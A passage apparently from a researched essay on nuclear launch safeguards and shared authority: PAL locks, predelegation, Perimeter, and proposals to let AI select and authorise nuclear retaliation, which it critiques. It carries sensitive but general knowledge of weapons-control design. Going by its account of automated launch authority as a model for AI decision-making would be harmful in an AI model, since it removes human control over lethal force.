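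Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in Europe but not the Minuteman missiles then entering service in the United States. In August 1963, a US Department of Defense memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), postponed a decision on locks for these missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles later received a lock, and its code has long been disputed.

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, before his academic career. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara had thought they were an effective safeguard, and was outraged when Blair told him what the code had been.

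Blair (2015) claimed that before 1977, launch crews had to set a panel in the underground launch centre to 00000000 before turning their keys. He said the missiles would not accept a launch command without that number, but every crew knew it. In a document prepared for Congress, the US Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

Both statements could be true, depending on what the Air Force meant by "used". On Blair's account, crews needed the number only when they were about to fire, and no president ever ordered a Minuteman attack. If "used" means entered for a real launch, the Air Force's sentence could be true even if the number was all zeros. If it means that zeros were never the working code, either Blair or the Air Force is wrong. Blair's account is hard to dismiss because he had operated the system, but it is still a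 former officer's testimony against an institution's denial. A crew checklist from before 1977 would be better evidence than either statement.

If Blair is right, the lock gave McNamara no control over the crews, because they already had everything they needed to open it. The separated keys would still have stopped an officer acting alone. But McNamara would have been wrong about which safeguard was preventing a launch, so he would not have known that the lock needed fixing.

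### Submarines and the British exception

American missile submarines went without such locks for much longer, and until the 1990s their crews needed no code from outside to launch. Most of the argument for leaving the locks out appears in Holifield's 1962 objection about ships. An ally or a thief had little chance of reaching a weapon on a submarine at sea, and a crew out of contact with its headquarters might be unable to receive a code when it most needed one. The main barrier to an unauthorised launch was the number of people on board who had to cooperate, including the captain and other officers with separate keys or duties. This is a stronger barrier than requiring two officers in a bunker to cooperate, but everyone involved lives on the same boat under the same captain. In Blair's more recent account, the order sent to submarine crews includes an unlock code, as it does for other forces.

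Britain has relied even more heavily on crew procedure. Its missile submarines can fire without a code from London if several crew members carry out their separate tasks. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its last nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, with a key like that of a bicycle lock. It also described documents from 1966 in which the government's chief scientific adviser recommended PALs and the Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that senior officers might defy their orders.

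Britain left its own weapons without locks partly out of pride, and partly because it keeps a small force and an attack on London could kill everyone who held the codes. The United States had more places to keep its codes and more ways to send them, so locks were less likely to prevent an authorised launch. American weapons assigned to British forces fell under Kennedy's programme, so for a time Britain had American weapons with locks and its own weapons without them.

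### Preventing an accidental detonation

An unauthorised launch needs somebody who intends it, but a nuclear weapon could also explode by accident because of a fire, a crash or an electrical fault. Holifield's letter listed these as separate problems, and they need separate remedies, because a two-person rule would not prevent a bomb from exploding in an aircraft fire.

A few weeks before that letter, in January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through several of its arming steps as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Designers have since used several methods to make such an outcome less likely:

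- **Environmental sensors** keep the weapon from arming until it has experienced conditions typical of its real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.
- **Strong links and weak links** control the electrical path to the detonators. The strong links stay open unless they receive a distinctive signal that stray current is very unlikely to imitate. The weak links are parts designed to fail early in a fire, which leaves the weapon dead before the strong links can give way.
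- **One-point safety** is a design standard for the chemical explosives that set off the nuclear reaction. If an impact ignites them at one point, the chance of a significant nuclear yield must be less than one in a million.
- **Insensitive explosives**, which some weapons use, are much harder to set off by fire or impact.

Even with these measures, the ordinary explosives in a nuclear weapon can scatter plutonium over a wide area without a nuclear explosion, as they did in bomber accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

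Related rules covered unauthorised use and accidents, even though the engineering differed. In a November memorandum, Kennedy (1963) approved a procedure for writing nuclear weapons safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for PALs. But rules did not guarantee that the weapons were safe. Reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) agreed with its conclusion that the wish to keep weapons ready for use had overridden concern for their safety. Secrecy made this worse, since even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the dangers.

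### What the safeguards check

The table compares the safeguards across six ways a weapon might go off wrongly. It assumes that each safeguard works as intended and that the crew cannot get the unlock code.

| What goes wrong | Two-person rule and separate keys | PAL | Order authentication | Safety devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer tries to launch alone | Stop it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
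| A whole crew decides to launch | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| An outsider sends a forged order | No effect | Stops it unless the outsider has the unlock code | Stops it | No effect |
| A weapon burns or falls from an aircraft | No effect | Not designed for this | No effect | Make a nuclear explosion very unlikely |
| The president orders a launch after a false warning | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
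| The president orders an unwise launch | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

In the last two cases the order is genuine, so it passes every check. Neither of the officers who turn the keys has seen the satellite data, and their procedure does not require them to judge whether the attack is real or the response sensible. The second officer confirms that the first is following a valid order, not that the president should have given it. A rule requiring agreement with the president's decision would have to apply higher up, among people who have the standing to refuse and know something about why the president wanted to launch.

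## What changes when launch authority is shared among several people?

States can share the decision to launch, not just the work of firing, in two ways. A concurrence rule adds someone who can stop a launch, because an order is valid only if a second official agrees. Predelegation adds people who can start a launch, because a leader gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions.

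Invented numbers can illustrate the risks of each arrangement. Suppose each official has a 0.01 chance of launching when a launch would be wrong, and a 0.10 chance of failing to launch when a launch would be right, because he or she is dead, out of contact or unwilling.

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance of wrongly failing to launch |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 0.01 | 0.10 |
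| Both must agree | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19 |
| Either may act | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Sharing launch authority between two officials raises the same always/never problem as locks on weapons. Requiring both to agree makes a wrongful launch a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of failing to retaliate. Letting either one launch alone has the reverse effect.

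The better rule depends on how often false alarms and real attacks occur. Adding a second official who must agree prevents 0.0099 wrongful launches per false alarm and causes 0.09 extra failures per real attack. If the two errors were equally bad, the second official would be worth adding if false alarms outnumbered real attacks by more than about nine to one. The United States has had several false alarms and no nuclear attack, which seems to favour requiring a second official to agree. Defenders of a single decision-maker would reply that the ratio could change, because an enemy who expects retaliation to fail has more reason to attack.

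As with the two-person rule, these figures hold only if the officials judge independently. Suppose that 0.008 of each official's 0.01 chance of launching wrongly comes from false warnings that would fool anyone. Requiring both to agree would then reduce the chance of a wrongful launch only from 0.01 to about 0.008.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, distinguishes people who can initiate a launch order from those who can only confirm or block it. If a president must propose a launch and a general must confirm it, the general has a veto. If either may propose a launch, the general can also press the president to agree to one. Both arrangements require two people to agree, but the general has more influence in the second.

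### Eisenhower's secret instructions

In the 1950s, American officials feared that a surprise attack would destroy Washington before the president could order retaliation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reconstructs how President Dwight Eisenhower responded. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers.

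What a commander could do depended on the attack. A 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, which the National Security Archive also published, describes three cases:

- Against bombers heading for the United States, or submarines about to fire at it, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president.
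- If Soviet forces attacked American forces abroad, a commander had to try to reach the president. If he could not, or if waiting meant a catastrophic defeat, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.
- If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of the Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union.

The permission lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor, but it covered more than retaliation for a destroyed capital. Burr (2001), who edited a later release of the documents, points out that the instructions generally did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with only conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

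Eisenhower repeatedly revised the wording of the instructions because he feared that a commander might assume authority "through accident or misinformation". In a June 1958 meeting he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he later insisted that nobody pass it further down without presidential approval. In November 1959 he told the deputy defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

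These precautions may not have worked everywhere. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon around 1960, later wrote that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to his subordinates. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, and his ships and bases often lost contact with Hawaii.

Eisenhower kept the instructions secret by giving them only to six or seven top commanders, who had to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out and restrict the weapons on their soil or even expel American forces. During the 1964 election campaign, Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved updated instructions that March. Bundy advised him to make a new statement in case Eisenhower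 accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Historians first published evidence of the arrangement in the early 1980s.

Secrecy weakened deterrence. If Soviet leaders did not know that American commanders could retaliate without orders from Washington, that ability could not discourage them from attacking Washington.

Predelegation gave these commanders conditional legal control and, once they were out of contact, much of the practical control. Each would have had to judge whether the conditions for acting had been met. In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. An accident that also cut communications would have made this mistake more likely,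 since the president's silence would have seemed to confirm an attack. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force, and McNamara recommended the 1964 update.

Whether any predelegation survives is unclear. President Bill Clinton reportedly rolled it back after the Soviet collapse, according to *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Washington research institute CSIS of how presidents have handled launch authority. But during Clinton's second term, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

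### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was severe.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also on board. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and brought the submarine to the surface.

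Historians dispute much of the popular story, in which the three officers had to agree before firing, two wanted to fire, and Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear war. Orlov described Savitsky consulting his colleagues rather than holding a formal vote, and the evidence for a three-officer rule comes from later recollections. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky ever ordered the torpedo prepared. Arkhipov himself thought the greatest danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight back.

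The captains' memories of their orders also conflict. In some accounts, they could use the nuclear torpedo only with Moscow's permission, but Ketov recalled an admiral telling them before departure that they could also use it if an attack tore a hole in the submarine. If Ketov was right, the Soviet navy had predelegated nuclear use to individual captains, and any check on a captain came from the others on board.

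The episode is therefore weak evidence for a formal concurrence rule. If Orlov's account is accurate, it is better evidence that a respected colleague can change a captain's mind without such a rule. Arkhipov had heard the same explosions as Savitsky and, like him, had heard nothing from Moscow, so people with the same evidence do not always make the same mistake. Whether or not the account is accurate, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no practical control over what the submarine's crew did next.

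### Who has to agree in each country

War on the Rocks reports that almost every nuclear state claims to have some form of two-person rule, but the rule often applies only to launch crews, while one leader makes the decision. The table below, based mainly on Wellerstein's reconstruction, shows who must agree to a launch and separates governments' public statements from outsiders' inferences.

| Country | Who must agree | Documented | Inferred or disputed |
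|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Military doctrine gives the president sole authority | Whether officers would refuse an order they thought illegal |
| Russia | Reportedly two of three: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff | Published doctrine gives the decision to the president | Whether a second official must agree, and whether the president must be one of the two |
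| United Kingdom | The prime minister alone | Official policy reserves the decision to the prime minister | Whether officers could in practice hold back an order |
| France | The president, perhaps with the head of the president's military staff | French law gives the order to the president | Whether the military officer holds half the codes and could block an order or begin one |
| China | Reportedly the heads of two committees, a single person at present | The Central Military Commission commands the missile forces | Whether two separate people would have to agree if different people held the posts |
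| India | The prime minister, perhaps with the Political Council | A 2003 government statement names the council, which the prime minister chairs, as the only body that can authorise use | Whether the prime minister needs the other members' agreement |
| Pakistan | The prime minister, perhaps with the National Command Authority | The prime minister has chaired the authority since 2010 | Whether the prime minister could act without the other members, or they without the prime minister |

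Experts disagree about how far India and Pakistan share launch authority. Wellerstein thinks both may work much like the United States, with the prime minister in the president's place. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, describes both countries, along with China and Israel, as having "more collective forms of decision-making". The disagreement is partly about whether a committee that meets under a leader can refuse that leader, which can't be determined from a list of its members.

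Requiring assent from two offices doesn't make a wrongful launch less likely if the same person holds both, as can happen under China's reported rule. The two assents are then perfectly dependent, so the chance of a wrongful launch in the earlier example would stay at 0.01. Wellerstein cites information that Israel avoids this problem by requiring both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, with another minister taking the second role when one person holds both posts.

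In Britain, the prime minister alone holds launch authority. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter might order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. Only the last would be predelegation, since in the other two cases the prime minister has already decided.

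### Two vetoes without legal authority

Officials have also tried to add a second judgement without changing the law. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger feared that Nixon might do something reckless. Kos and Gibbons say Schlesinger told military officials not to carry out "any emergency order coming from the president" without informing him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published by War on the Rocks, adds that Nixon was drinking heavily at the time and talking bombastically about nuclear weapons.

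Schlesinger had no legal authority to impose this condition. The condition could still have given him some practical control if the officers who received a launch order had called him before passing it on. Nobody knows whether they would have, because Nixon never ordered a launch. As Blair says, the system was designed to "speedily enable, not block" a launch. An officer would have had to choose within minutes between the president's authenticated order and the secretary's instruction.

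On 8 January 2021, two days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, General Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the launch procedures with senior officers in the Pentagon's command centre. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* that he told the officers to involve him in any launch order and asked each to confirm that they understood. According to the Congressional Research Service, Milley wrote in a memorandum to Congress that September that the chairman would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed".

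If the existing procedure already included the chairman, Milley was only reminding officers to follow it. But the reminder could still have changed what happened, because an officer who might have sent an unusual order straight to the crews would now have called Milley first, giving him a chance to argue with the president. Unlike Schlesinger, Milley did not claim a right to stop an order, so his influence would have depended on persuasion and on how long the officers were prepared to wait.

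Both interventions made a reckless launch less likely, but they could also have delayed a proper one. Congress and the public also could not judge an arrangement they did not know about. Wellerstein thinks an ad hoc veto may be the worst option, because nobody can predict whether it will work unless the order is obviously insane. He challenges people who are reassured by the prospect of military disobedience to explain why the law should not openly provide for it.

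Confusion over who is in charge can arise even when nobody distrusts the president. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered bomber crews on alert to stay close to their posts. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that this might have raised the alert level and then told reporters, wrongly, that he was next in line after the vice president. The card with Reagan's authentication codes ended up in a hospital bag with his clothes.

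### Proposals for a second signature

Proposals for an American law requiring someone besides the president to approve a nuclear launch go back at least to 1972, when Representative Ron Dellums introduced a bill requiring Congress to authorise any first use of nuclear weapons. In 1975 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders should decide on first use by majority vote. A 2017 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require a declaration of war that expressly authorised a nuclear strike. Its supporters have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025.

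Wellerstein describes these bills as no-first-use policies in disguise, because he doubts that Congress would ever agree to a nuclear strike. Singh worries that Congress could deadlock, for example if the House voted for a strike and the Senate refused, and that an enemy could attack while lawmakers debated. A smaller group might avoid these problems. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the president to get the consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House, who are next in the line of succession.

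*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes keeping the decision within the executive branch. Before a first use, the secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a deputy to do this. Betts and Waxman want to prevent a launch without proper deliberation, but also to stop officers from refusing a lawful order because they doubt it. Officers would know from the certificates when to obey, and would have legal support for refusing if one was missing. The certificates would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to inject a false order.

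Opponents of sharing launch authority argue that it is unconstitutional because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, a role they say nobody else can share. Singh notes that the earlier Articles of Confederation let Congress direct military operations, and that the drafters of the Constitution left that power out. But the Constitution does let Congress make rules for the armed forces, and law professor Dakota Rudesill points out that Congress already regulates how presidents approve covert action and foreign surveillance. Rudesill's *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* proposes a similar law for nuclear weapons, which would require proper deliberation when there is time for it but would not give anyone besides the president a vote. No court has settled the constitutional question.

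Singh replies on behalf of Betts and Waxman that the two officials would only certify facts about the order, so they might confirm that an order was authentic and legal even if both considered it unwise. This makes the proposal easier to defend in court but also a weaker check. In an interview for Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, however, Blair described a version in which the attorney general would have to find that the strike was proportionate and that no alternative would be sufficient. This would require the attorney general to judge most of the president's decision, which would give the president's lawyers more to object to.

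**Would it be too slow?** Betts and Waxman answer that the requirement "would not apply under conditions of enemy attack". Singh agrees and thinks a short delay would matter only if the president wanted to strike first to prevent an imminent attack. But during a false alarm, officials believe that an enemy attack is under way. Unless the law demanded proof of an actual attack, the exemption would remove the second signature when a mistaken president most needed someone to disagree. Wellerstein sees a related problem with no-first-use rules, which might leave a president free to retaliate on any scale without a check after a nuclear terrorist attack or a single missile from a small state.

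A president could try to get round a refusal by dismissing the official and asking the next one. Nixon did this in October 1973, when his attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating him, and the next official in line fired him. In the earlier example, a president who could try three independent officials in turn would raise the chance of a wrongful launch from 0.0001 to about 0.0003, still far below the 0.01 chance when the president decides alone. Appointing a loyalist would weaken the safeguard more, since an official who approved half of all wrongful orders would reduce the risk only to 0.005. Singh therefore wants the Senate to examine nominees for these posts more carefully, and argues that a political crisis over a dismissal would be far better than a nuclear war.

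Involving more people does not necessarily produce more restraint. Kos and Gibbons recall that in 1962 the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Under a concurrence rule, aggressive advisers cannot start a war by themselves, but they might not stop a president who agrees with them. Wellerstein adds that small groups are prone to groupthink, while members of large groups may each leave the responsibility to someone else.

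Sharing launch authority could weaken deterrence. A CSIS working group recorded the concern that extra steps could delay a response and make American threats less credible to enemies and allies. An enemy might also try to prevent retaliation by killing one of the people who had to agree. Wellerstein proposes a rule that would return authority to a single decision-maker under conditions set beforehand. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter propose such a rule for cases where the president cannot reach the others in time.

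Suppose, in the earlier example, that 0.08 of each official's 0.10 chance of failing to launch comes from being dead or out of contact, and 0.02 from refusing. Suppose also that both must agree if both are available, but that if only one is available, that person decides alone. The chance of failing to launch then falls from 0.19 to 0.046, and the chance of a wrongful launch rises from 0.0001 to 0.0017, assuming that officials are out of contact equally often during false alarms. Both results are better than those for a single official, though a president could avoid the need for agreement by pretending that the other person was unavailable. In 0.0064 of cases, neither official would be available, and no rule about which of them must agree could produce a launch.

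## What changes when launch authority is given to a machine?

Every rule for sharing launch authority fails if an attack kills or cuts off everyone the rule names. In the earlier example, both officials were unavailable in 0.64% of cases, but that figure assumed that their absences were independent. A missile that destroyed the capital could make both unavailable at once, along with most of their successors.

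Predelegation, as in Eisenhower's secret instructions, is one way to keep retaliation possible after decapitation. Another is a machine that detects an attack and a loss of contact with the leaders, then either sends the launch order or passes on the authority to send it. Both require the leader to decide in advance what would justify a launch. A commander can still interpret the leader's instructions at the time, whereas a machine applies the conditions its designers gave it.

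### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, Perimeter, in the early 1980s. Many people call it Dead Hand. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) is based on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped build the system. The journalist David Hoffman also drew on Yarynich for *The Dead Hand* (2009), so the two accounts are not independent. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but settled on one that left the last step to duty officers.

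The process, as Thompson describes it, had five steps:

1. A high official switched the system on during a crisis. Until then it lay semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they found signs of one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If the link was dead, the system transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
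5. If the people in the bunker chose to launch, command rockets took off first and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

Beudot adds in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the missiles could have left their silos even if their crews were dead. Accounts differ on how many people were in the bunker. Beudot mentions three duty officers, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes a single man with a launch button.

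Requiring several conditions made a false launch less likely, since an earthquake would not normally produce radiation or cut the line to Moscow. But an accidental nuclear explosion near the General Staff could have met all the conditions by shaking the ground, releasing radiation and destroying the line.

The officers in the bunker could then have refused to launch, but they would have had little basis for deciding. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do there, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." If officers launched half the time, whatever had really happened, they would halve the chance of a wrongful launch, but also the chance of retaliating after a real attack. To do better than chance, they would need evidence that the sensors had not already given them, such as a radio broadcast from a supposedly destroyed city.

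The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although a system meant to deter an enemy should be public. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to habit and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, told him that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who might otherwise have launched too early in a crisis. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait to see whether a warning was real.

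If this worked, Perimeter gave living leaders more practical control, because it made waiting to launch less dangerous. The claim is plausible but hard to check. It comes from interviews more than twenty years later with people who worked on the system, and they have reason to remember it as a safety measure rather than a doomsday machine.

### What is known about Perimeter today

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Perimeter came online in 1985 and has been an open secret since 1993. Later reports conflict. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* says that Russia took a modernised version off duty in June 1995 under an arms control treaty, but also says that there is no reliable public information. In 2009 Yarynich told Thompson that Russia was continuously upgrading the system, though he wasn't sure whether the final control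 was still a button or had become a key or switch.

The best-placed witness, Viktor Yesin, commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s and later described Perimeter as improved and functioning. His rank makes the claim more credible, but Russia also benefits if Americans believe it. No public source establishes whether the system is switched on in peacetime, which sensors it now uses, or whether officers still take the final step to launch. If upgrades have removed the officers, Perimeter is now the fully automatic system that Soviet planners once rejected.

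### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, less than half the time a submarine-launched missile takes. They also feared that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command network before the main attack.

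Lowther and McGiffin considered three solutions. The United States could build forces more likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place weapons close to its enemies, so that those enemies had equally short warning times and a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth. The president would choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this would go further than Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

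Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described how such a system might work. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would have to step in if their results differed.

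The planning sessions are the most persuasive part of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents do not take part in the command system's regular exercises, so a president would face a real attack without having practised. A president who had spent days on the options in peacetime would understand them better than one who first heard them in a one-minute briefing. But a president could get this benefit without automatic mode, by holding the same sessions and still making the final decision.

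Michael Depp and Paul Scharre object to automatic mode in War on the Rocks, arguing that machines often lack the understanding of context that helped the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov recognise a false alarm in 1983. Machines cannot easily be trained to have this understanding, because there is almost no real data on nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin themselves note that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practise nuclear war that way.

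Like officers who must agree on a launch, algorithms under the same rule might all make the same mistake, especially if engineers trained them on the same satellite records. Requiring agreement also brings back the problem the system is meant to solve, because if the algorithms disagree after an attack has killed the president and his successors, nobody is left with the authority to settle the matter.

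Faster software also doesn't help if the sensors miss a weapon, as they might with a stealthy cruise missile. Forces that can survive an attack are better protection, and the United States already has submarines that can wait for orders. Lowther and McGiffin would reply that submarines are useless if nobody is alive to send the order. That risk is a reason to protect the line of succession and the airborne command posts, or to predelegate launch authority to commanders, before automating the decision.

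Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on nuclear policy, concluded in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that removing people from the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". In his view, the United States has planned extensively for decapitation and can trust its forces to obey a launch order. Integrating AI into nuclear operations also seems to be a low priority for the Pentagon. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI's other uses.

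### Does Russia have a better reason?

McGuire thinks an automated system makes more sense for Russia. According to ChinaTalk, he said Russian leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons, have a less professional military, and have more reason to doubt that orders would get through after a decapitation strike.

Distrust of officers explains only part of Perimeter's design. Its command rockets send codes straight to the missiles, bypassing launch crews who might hesitate, but leaders who distrusted their officers would hardly have left the final step to an officer in a bunker. Fear of an attack that kills the leadership explains both the rockets and the bunker. Russia would also have more to lose than the United States from a surprise attack on fixed bases, because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on land.

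These are reasons for Russia to value assured retaliation more, but they do not make its sensors more accurate. If the Russian military is less reliable, the people who maintain the automated system could be less reliable too.

### Can automation make a threat more believable?

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to ensure retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation to support an invasion. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction.

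Strategists compare the problem to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes a similar move, because the computer will not reconsider at the last moment.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, he announced that Russian computers would launch automatically if they detected a NATO attack. The threat was to use "at least one" weapon because a massive strike might have seemed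 unbelievable whether Putin or the computers controlled it, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | British members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
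| Design | Each person read one of the two versions | Each person read one of the two versions | Each person read both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 percentage points lower |
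| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Participants in the automated condition were told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed this wording from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect.

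The automated threat made members of parliament more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the study did not test either explanation. With only 117 members, it could also have missed a modest difference in how likely they thought a launch was.

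The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Real governments might not have that confirmation. Putin could falsely claim to have switched the system on, or could secretly keep a way to stop it. The threat is most credible if he cannot stop the system, but then he also cannot correct a false alarm.

An automated threat can make nuclear war more likely even if it works better. Suppose, for illustration, that when Putin controls the launch, there is a 50% chance that NATO crosses his line and a 39% chance that he would then launch, as the members of parliament estimated. The chance of a launch is about 20% (0.50 × 0.39). Now suppose automation reduces the chance of NATO crossing to 41% but makes a launch certain if it does. The chance of a launch rises to 41%. Putin would get his way more often, 59% of the time instead of 50%, but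 the risk of nuclear war would roughly double, even before counting false alarms.

### What players did when their networks were vulnerable

Leaders might also turn to automation because they fear losing contact with their forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this fear in war games held between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

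The researchers randomly varied whether a team could hack the enemy's command network and whether the enemy could hack the team's. In both cases the team learned that the hack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching.

Vulnerable teams that could not hack the enemy never used nuclear weapons, even though they risked losing the chance to. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that could hack and were not vulnerable used them, as did 11% of those that could hack but were also vulnerable. No other team did. Many players said that being vulnerable had made them more cautious about nuclear use.

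Some vulnerable teams nevertheless loosened control over the weapons. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the enemy it had done so. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The third team may have been bluffing, since it put "announce" in quotation marks.

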